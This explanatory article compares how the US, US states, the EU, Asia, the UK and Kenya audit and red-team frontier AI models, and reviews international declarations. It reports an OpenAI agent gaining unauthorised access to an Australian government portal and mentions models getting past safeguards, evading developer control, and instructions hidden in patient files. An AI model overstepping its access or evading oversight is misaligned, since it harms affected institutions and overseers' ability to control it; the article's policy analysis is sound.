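# International coordination of AI audits, red-teaming and liability

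## What AI audits, red-teaming and liability are, and why borders matter

An AI audit is a check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its makers can fix the faults. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Governments, companies and courts use these and a few related procedures to judge whether an AI system is safe enough, and to decide who is responsible for the damage when it is not. Companies sell AI systems across borders, but the rules for checking them are mostly national.

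### From a standard to a remedy

In a hypothetical case, a developer in the United States trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A company in Singapore uses the model to build a medication assistant, and a hospital in Kenya buys the assistant so that nurses can ask it about doses.

Someone has to set a standard before anyone can check whether a system meets it. Here the standard might be that the assistant must not name a dose until it has the patient's weight. Standards can come from a law, a standards organisation or the developer's own published policy, which may require very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a detailed proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, gives the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release. An auditor could confirm that claim, but the public would learn almost nothing from it.

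The evidence comes from evaluations, which are tests that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. TruthfulQA, for example, asks a model 817 questions from 38 fields and gives it a percentage score for truthfulness. *Auditing large language models* (2023), an early blueprint for such audits, points out that a high score does not mean the model is truthful in a specialised field. The Kenyan hospital would therefore still need a test about doses.

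Red-teamers deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. They might pose as a nurse in a hurry, or hide an instruction to the assistant inside a patient's file. The practice came from military war games by way of cybersecurity, and according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew of it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. Microsoft's red team, which drew on its work with more than 100 products for *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), imitates real attacks on the finished product because tests of the model alone miss part of what an attacker can reach. Some organisers also invite members of the public, who test for problems that experts overlook, and *Reality Check* (2025) recommends mixing the two groups. The results also depend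 on how hard the testers try. In tests summarised by the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, so a team that stopped after two would probably have reported a safer system.

An auditor then judges the evidence. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations issue jointly, defines an audit as gathering relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set beforehand. *Auditing large language models* calls this a compliance audit and distinguishes it from a risk audit, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. A compliance audit under Singapore's rules shows only whether the assistant meets those rules, whereas a risk audit's list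 of the assistant's dangerous failures is useful to a Kenyan regulator whatever Kenya's rules are. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) recounts a well-known AI example, in which the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that the US justice system uses to predict reoffending, and found systemic racial bias.

Some laws require a conformity assessment before a product goes on sale. This is a demonstration that a product or organisation meets specified requirements. The EU's AI Act will in certain cases require a face-recognition system to be assessed by a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by an EU member state. Accreditation is a recognised body's formal confirmation that an auditor or laboratory is competent and impartial. Evaluators of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability,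 mostly work without accreditation. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, called for a body to accredit them, arguing that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors the companies choose.

An auditor's judgment has little effect until someone acts on it. A regulator might keep the medication assistant off the market. A court might order compensation for a patient who received a wrong dose, and the patient might sue the hospital, the Singapore company or the US developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that a favourable audit will help a company in court, as evidence that it followed good practice. However, under ISO/IEC's definitions, a certificate does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. Insurers also want audits, because without them they cannot tell a careful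 developer from a careless one and so cannot set a sensible premium.

Incident reporting lets authorities correct any of the earlier steps after a harm or near miss. Someone who learns of the incident tells the authorities, who can then suspend a certificate, order a new audit or rewrite the standard. But OpenAI conceded, in a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community yet had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

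Even a complete chain like this can have little effect. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology notes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### The model, the product and the organisation

An auditor can examine the model, a product built on it, or the organisation that made the model. *Auditing large language models* proposed a separate audit for each.

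A model audit takes place after training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. Auditors measure the model's performance, its response to unexpected inputs and how easily an outsider can extract its training data, among other things. In a product audit, they check whether the intended use is legal and what effects the product has over time, so they have to keep monitoring it after release. In an audit of the organisation, they examine how the developer manages quality, who is responsible for what, and whether it has recorded its main design choices. This requires more access than the other two audits, to staff, documents and training data, and the full report usually stays private.

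In the invented case, a model audit might show that the model misreads decimal commas. A product audit might show that the screen cuts off the assistant's warnings, and an audit of the developer might show that it releases updates without repeating its safety tests. Each fault could hurt a patient, and an auditor examining the wrong object would probably miss it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw a conclusion about the whole. It adds that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. So the quality of an audit in Singapore depends on access that only a company in the United States can grant.

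### Who does the checking

Developers test their own systems first. They know the systems best, but outsiders have less reason to trust their findings than anyone else's. Verma and colleagues report that companies rarely share the results of internal audits and that the public does not regard these audits as independent. Hiring an outside consultant does not necessarily make an audit independent, because ISO/IEC's definitions count work by a consultant whom the company controls as the company's own.

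A private auditor counts as a third party only if it is independent of both the developer and the developer's customers. In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that chooses and pays its own auditor also still has to show that the auditor is free to report unfavourable findings. The Center for Democracy and Technology surveys other designs, including independent organisations that certify models, a single semi-independent testing body, and evaluators who work inside the companies.

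Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. This is some of the better evidence that outside testing helps. Testers usually need a contract with the developer to see non-public information, and the public rarely sees the terms.

Journalists, academics and affected communities also audit AI systems, mostly from the outside, as ProPublica did. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, wants them to have a larger role. It argues that audits by the companies alone will not earn public trust (IPIE, 2024).

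### Why borders matter

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The same weights can serve users in a hundred countries, so a flaw in them appears everywhere at once, and in principle one good test for it would be enough for all those countries. But the harm a flaw causes varies from place to place. IPIE found that most audits so far took place in North America and Europe, were published in English and dealt with effects there, although the effects in poorer countries may differ substantially.

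The people and machines involved are also in different countries. Suppose the medication assistant's developer is in the United States, the company that deploys the model is in Singapore, the servers and usage logs are in Ireland, and the injured patient is in Kenya. Kenya's regulator can question the hospital, but it has no direct authority over the company that trained the model or the one that holds the logs.

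Something close to this happened on 18 June 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps on its own, gained unauthorised access to non-public parts of an Australian government portal for health-spending statistics. The government said that the agent had reached no personal information. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Australia's security agencies had not noticed. OpenAI told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, in an email to a department's generic address, and officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until a technical briefing later that month. The damage was small, but Australia relied on a foreign company to tell it about the breach, and that company decided when and how to do so. An Australian inquiry was to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI could face criminal charges,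 which is a separate matter from compensation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a check at a single moment can soon be out of date, because developers change their models and the products around them so often. It proposes an expiry date for each audit finding, and would downgrade the finding automatically after any material change. If a second country relies on the certificate, it also has to learn of the change.

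Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are harder still. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. A regulator who withdraws approval can stop sales of a product at home, but copies of the weights will keep working everywhere else. In late 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Its 2026 edition adds that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. *Frontier AI Auditing* deals only with closed models, so even a very thorough audit scheme of that kind would not address open-weight ones.

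### Three degrees of coordination

Governments have met cross-border problems of this sort before, in chemicals, medicines and banking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, describes their responses as a continuum in *Why does international regulatory co‑operation matter and what is it?*

Information sharing is the least demanding option. Each country keeps its own rules and audits and tells the others what it finds. The 182 member countries of the World Organisation for Animal Health share reports of disease outbreaks through an online system, and governments could exchange AI incident reports and test results in the same way. Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's audits or certificates while keeping their own rules, so Kenya might accept an audit from Singapore. Harmonisation goes furthest and makes the rules the same, or nearly so. The OECD's *International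 Regulatory Co-operation*, a 2013 review, described governments moving away from complete harmonisation towards more flexible arrangements such as mutual recognition.

Closer coordination can save money. The OECD estimates that its agreement on sharing chemical test data, together with common safety tools, saves more than €309 million a year, and calls this a rare case in which anyone has measured the gain. The drawbacks are harder to measure. A country may end up with different rules from those it would have chosen, and it gives up some sovereignty, or feels that it does. Differences in enforcement can also cause friction even where rules are closely aligned, as Canada and the United States have found.

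The OECD considers international cooperation most necessary where problems inherently cross borders, where countries have a strong incentive to work together, or where a field has settled science and shared methods, as chemical testing does. AI plainly crosses borders, but its methods are much less settled than those of chemical testing. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described rapid growth in AI auditing with no consistent standard to guide it.

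People who want better checks on AI disagree about how far countries should coordinate them. Some want common standards and an international body, some want countries to recognise each other's audits, some would leave the matter to each country, and some would rely on a worldwide profession of independent auditors. Much of the disagreement is about five questions: whether fragmentation makes audits weaker or only more expensive, whether tests give comparable results when different people run them, whether incident reports and auditors' access will cross borders, who pays for harm abroad, and whether any of these approaches can work without the United States and China.

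## The checks one AI model faces in different countries

Suppose the US developer behind the medication assistant releases a new frontier model worldwide in December 2026. Training the model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the developer earned more than $500 million last year. Several laws use those two figures to define which developers they cover. The developer will do most of the required testing itself. It can release the model in the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the UK without waiting for official approval, but it would need approval first in China.

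### The US government tests by agreement

No US federal statute requires the developer to let anyone test the model. The government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models by voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). CAISI tests a model before release and discusses the results with the developer, which decides what to do if the model does badly.

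An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a further review. A classified benchmarking process determines which models are "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Developers can then share these models with the government before release, and Newsday reported that the White House described the sharing as voluntary. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for its review, but the signed order cut this to 30 after objections from industry, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

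*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House met the leading companies in August and produced a voluntary framework for these reviews, but kept the text private. An outsider therefore cannot look up the rules of the review, or even the threshold that brings a model into it. On 9 September a coalition asked the president to release the text, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants mandatory disclosures and access to the courts whenever the government tries to restrict a model.

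The six companies' voluntary pledges to hire private auditors come from a White House accord. They signed it in September 2026, and it also covers internal controls and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no dates until December, when, according to Stan, the White House published a timetable. Besides hiring its auditor, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

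If the developer is one of the six, it could keep all its December promises and still release the model before the auditor has examined anything. The timetable does not define an external auditor or specify who must receive the auditor's report. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but is not one of the six, so even the voluntary federal checks differ by company.

In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal for compulsory federal testing, under which CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, however, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. The proposal also relied on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. The institute thought the government might do the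 work faster itself, since there were only about five frontier labs to assess.

### State laws and the first compulsory audit

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as sharing the same core template. The heaviest duties fall on developers above both thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue, so all three laws cover the developer in this example.

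California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can comply without using any, as long as it says so. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's law and parts of the EU AI Act as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks.

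New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and works in much the same way, though lawyers have described its thresholds differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that New York also sets a threshold of more than $100 million in computing costs and counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. Those figures match the act as the legislature first passed it. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the amended act's definitions and thresholds closely match those in Illinois's law, which suggests that the older figures no longer apply.

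Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026 requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The Illinois auditor mainly examines the organisation, checking whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. Compliance includes following the safety framework that the developer wrote. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires that framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but lets the developer choose most of the tests and thresholds.

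The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the bill's first chamber gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the documents on its own premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay the auditor if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

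Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report must explain each deviation from the act and recommend improvements. Levi and colleagues explain that a bad report does not by itself take the model off the market, but the attorney general can sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is also a violation. The developer of a model released in December 2026 would face its first compulsory audit more than a year later.

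In September 2026, California adopted two laws regulating AI auditors. Neither requires developers to undergo audits, although Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, refers to the state's "new audit requirements". SB 813 expressly rules out such a requirement, as the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge market rates but may not depend on the company they assess.

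The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) points out that both laws use this term only for checks of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures how well a model can write malware would probably fall outside this definition.

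The final text of AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the auditor's report to list anything within the scope of the audit that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence rules by following those of their own profession.

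Virginia approved a bill on independent verification organisations in April 2026, with effect from July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). McNerney's office nevertheless called SB 813 the first such law in the nation.

All these state laws may yet face a federal challenge. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a process for identifying state AI policies the administration might contest, and a task force the Justice Department created in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws. Under Illinois's first-chamber text, a developer could comply by meeting a designated federal standard instead, if that standard was at least as strict on incident reports and required independent audits. There is no such option for an audit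 under another state's law or a foreign one.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers the model from the day the developer offers it in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning its failures could do large-scale harm across the EU. The example model was trained with at least ten times that many. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

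The act lets the developer do this testing alone. Companies may also sign a Code of Practice from July 2025 to show that they comply. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model as well, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched in good time and found nobody suitable. They also commit to giving some outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must still satisfy the act in another way.

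Signatories send their results to the Commission's AI Office in a report on each model, and the public may get only a summary. The AI Office does not approve models before release, but if it lacks information or suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has the strongest formal powers over the model of the Western governments, but they are only a few months old.

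A separate part of the act requires products for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and face recognition, to pass a conformity assessment before sale. The company that makes the product usually carries out the assessment itself, except for certain face-recognition systems and products that already need outside approval. A company that built a hiring tool on the example model would have faced this duty from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028.

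### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the American states, but a model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how much harm it could do. If the example model meets them, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The developer can do the testing itself. Large foreign companies also need a representative in the country.

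The ministry can investigate and order corrections, but it can impose fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and it promised not to impose any for at least the first year. In the EU, a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million for a comparable failure.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government study harmful cases and advise the companies involved. It imposes no fines and requires no tests. The Japan AI Safety Institute has published voluntary guides to evaluation and red-teaming.

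China's rules apply to generative AI services that are offered to the public in mainland China and could shape public opinion, including most chatbots. They have no threshold for computing power. Before launch, the company must complete a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, but the regulator also tests the service and can refuse to register it.

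The tests are also unusually specific. A technical document of February 2024, which has since become a national standard, listed 31 kinds of risk, from undermining state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. To test for excessive caution, the document also required that the model refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of questions it ought to answer. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results.

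In practice, the example model would probably never undergo these tests. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so a "worldwide" release by an American developer usually excludes the only country that would delay it.

### The United Kingdom and Kenya

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testing teams. It has tested frontier models before release since 2024 under voluntary agreements, and no general law requires developers to cooperate with it. The institute gives its findings to the developer and publishes some of them, but it cannot stop a release. The government has promised legislation on the most powerful models since 2024 but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

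Kenya, where nurses use the medication assistant, has much less capacity. It published a national AI strategy in March 2025, but at the end of that year it had no AI statute and no testing institute comparable to the British one. Its best-established tool is the Data Protection Act of 2019. If the assistant's use of patient data poses a high risk to patients' rights, the hospital must assess the effects on data protection and send its assessment to the Data Commissioner 60 days before it starts using the data. The hospital has no right to see inside the model. Its assessment could show that patient records leave the country without proper protection, but not whether the model gets a child's dose right.

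Kenya belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes that was founded in 2024. Membership puts Kenya in contact with better-equipped testers but gives it no legal right to their results.

### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction | Who checks what | Who sees the result | Consequence of failure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
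| US federal government | CAISI tests models by agreement; six companies are to hire external auditors | Developer and government; no publication duty | None fixed | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| California | Developer assesses catastrophic risk; state will register auditors | Public sees summaries | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | SB 53 in force; auditor registry from 2029 |
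| New York | Developer assesses catastrophic risk | Public sees developer's disclosures | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Adopted; in effect January 2027 |
| Illinois | Third party audits developer's compliance every year | State and public see redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Adopted; audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Developer tests model, with outside evaluators under the code; AI Office can also test | AI Office; public may see summaries | Fine up to 3% of turnover; restriction or recall | Model duties in force; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 |
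| South Korea | Developer assesses risk | Ministry | Correction order; fine up to 30 million won | In force; grace period for fines |
| Japan | Developer, following official guides if it wishes | Developer decides | Government advice | In force, without penalties |
| China | Company assesses public service; regulator tests it too | Regulator | No registration, so no lawful launch | In force |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Developer; public sees some findings | None fixed | Voluntary |
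| Kenya | Hospital assesses its use of personal data | Data Commissioner | Penalties under data protection law | Data law in force; no AI-specific duty at end of 2025 |

### Where the rules do not match

If the developer had built a somewhat smaller model, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would still count as a systemic risk in the EU, but it would fall outside the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and below South Korea's threshold. A start-up with a much larger model and $100 million in revenue would be exempt from the Illinois audit but not from the EU's duties. Neither company could work out its position in Washington from public documents.

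The laws also cover different dangers. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The EU's code covers similar dangers but adds large-scale harmful manipulation of people. China's list is mostly about what a chatbot tells its users, so a developer could have complete test results for Illinois and still have almost nothing that the Chinese regulator wants to see.

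The rules also differ on what makes an auditor independent. Under California's AB 1405, an audit firm cannot assign a lead reviewer who left the developer six months ago after running the safety process under review, because the law requires a gap of 12 months. The first-chamber text of the Illinois act has no waiting period, but it bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer and requires the report to describe any conflicts of interest among the staff. The EU's code also calls for independence, but the qualifications it lists are mostly expertise and good information security. California's two laws describe auditors differently, although the governor signed them on the same day. SB 813 names academic institutions and nonprofits among possible auditors, while AB 1405 mentions only persons, partnerships and corporations.

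Suppose next that the developer learns at noon on 1 March 2028 that it lost control of the model and that someone died as a result. It must report this to New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March. If it has signed the EU's code, it has until 11 March to report under the code, which allows ten days after a death. California's deadline is 16 March. If more lives are in immediate danger, Illinois also requires the developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

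The confidentiality rules may be the hardest to reconcile in a single audit. The Illinois text would require a redacted report on the developer's website within 30 days, while California's law requires the auditor only to deliver its report to the company. The AI Office must protect trade secrets in the material it receives, and part of the American federal process is classified. The Illinois text would let officials share incident reports with the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention foreign regulators.

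The two states also have different rules on keeping audit documents. AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to keep the documents that support its findings for at least ten years. In Illinois, the first-chamber text lets the developer forbid the auditor from copying or keeping them. From 2029, an audit firm that wants one audit to serve in both states will need the developer's permission to keep these documents.

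## The case for common standards and an international body

One set of rules for every country would spare the audit firm this trouble. Supporters of common standards welcome that, but they worry more that a faulty model can do harm everywhere while only one government has direct power over its developer. They therefore want governments to agree on which tests a frontier model must pass before release. They also want someone other than the developer and its home government to be able to verify that it passed.

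If Kenya, Singapore and the United States all adopted the same test for the medication assistant's doses, Kenya would still not know whether the developer had run the test properly, or whether the hospital was using the version that passed. It would have to trust the American regulator. A government that hosts a leading developer has some reason to be lenient, because it gets the jobs and the tax revenue while other countries bear much of the harm. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by the research organisation GovAI of a plan for an international body, concludes that national and regional rules alone will not be enough.

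Scientists and former politicians made similar demands before governments did. In September 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson were among those who signed a letter asking for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* described the United States and China as unlikely to slow down to enact them. A year later, two groups of governments signed their own texts.

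### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the first text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September 2026. By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Australia's prime minister signed eleven days after OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach of its health-spending portal.

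The leaders ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks, but do not promise laws that would make the testing compulsory. They also do not specify how much access is enough, so an evaluator who can only send the model questions and one who can examine its weights might both qualify.

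They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Lastly, they ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold (a level of ability that governments consider dangerous). The text includes no specific thresholds and leaves open whether the institution would do the verifying itself.

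None of this is legally binding. The Call has no deadlines, budget or penalties, and a leader can join by endorsing it. Kenya, Singapore and Ireland signed, so in the medication example the patient, the deployer and the usage logs are in signatory countries, but the developer is not. Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India among the absent, although the British prime minister had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement through the G20.

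### The Paris Declaration

France, Japan and the UK did sign the second text, which President Emmanuel Macron put to governments and AI companies in Paris on 9 November. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, which lists nine of each. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, and omits the company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral appear on both lists.

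The signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and test methods. They single out the loss of human control over a model and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could" hold red-teaming protocols and test results. The repository is probably the most useful promise in the text, because a country without a testing institute could look up how others had tested a model. However, the signatories would decide what is sensitive.

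In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Their promise to support outside evaluators is weaker. It applies only where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could probably keep it without changing what it already does.

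The third is to share information and warn each other early. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, but on serious incidents the signatories recognise only the value of classifying them in the same way and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

The declaration is a political statement that nobody can enforce in court. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that it sets no shared limits on risk and reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized it for lacking enforcement power. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, though the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

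The Paris text also proposes less than the Call on institutions. It includes no new international body and leaves national authorities to set and supervise standards, so a government could sign it and still oppose an international inspectorate. The French and Dutch copies list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian copy does not mention it there.

Earlier experience suggests that the common format will be hard to get right. The declaration builds on the Hiroshima process, a G7 scheme in which organisations describe how they reduce the risks of advanced AI. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, reviewed the first round of reports and found that the scheme's flexibility let diverse organisations take part but made their reports harder to compare. It was also unclear whom the reports were for.

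### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a detailed plan for an International AI Organization that would certify countries for their oversight of AI and leave companies to national regulators. The plan does not cover military AI.

Member states would first agree on minimum standards for how a government oversees AI. Each would then write those standards into its own laws and supervise its own developers. The organisation would examine each country's oversight and certify the country if it met the standards. According to the abstract of *International Governance of Civilian AI*, members would put pressure on other countries by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified country. They would also control exports of specialised AI hardware to uncertified countries, and a country might have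 to impose both restrictions to be certified itself.

Governments benefit because no international inspector has to enter a company's offices or see its model weights. A country can also regulate more strictly than the standards require, or meet them in its own way.

GovAI's summary names the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, as one of the models. ICAO sets aviation safety standards and audits the national authorities responsible for enforcing them. It cannot ground an airline, but when it finds problems, countries can restrict access to airports that airlines want to use. In 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified its airlines, and ICAO published a warning. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the United States later downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which kept Thai airlines from opening routes there. Thailand had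 to certify its airlines again, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017.

This would be harder with AI. Authorities can refuse to let an aircraft land, but a model can reach its users over the internet, and customs officers cannot stop a download of open weights. The import ban would also cover products with AI anywhere in their supply chain. If the Singapore company had used an uncertified model to write part of the assistant's code, an inspector would be unlikely to discover this from the finished product.

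The ban could also hurt the countries that impose it. The United States might well fail certification because its federal testing is only voluntary. If Kenya belonged to the organisation, it would have to keep the medication assistant out of its hospitals. Its nurses would lose a tool that they may have no good substitute for, while the American developer would lose only a small customer. A ban by the EU and Japan together would matter far more to the developer. The plan therefore needs some large markets to join early and be willing to do without some of the best models for a while.

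Other researchers would give an international scheme more direct power over developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals of this kind and recommends a treaty requiring developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty would solve the problem of a lenient home government, but each country would have to let foreigners help decide whether its most valuable companies may continue their work.

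### A board to keep audit standards current

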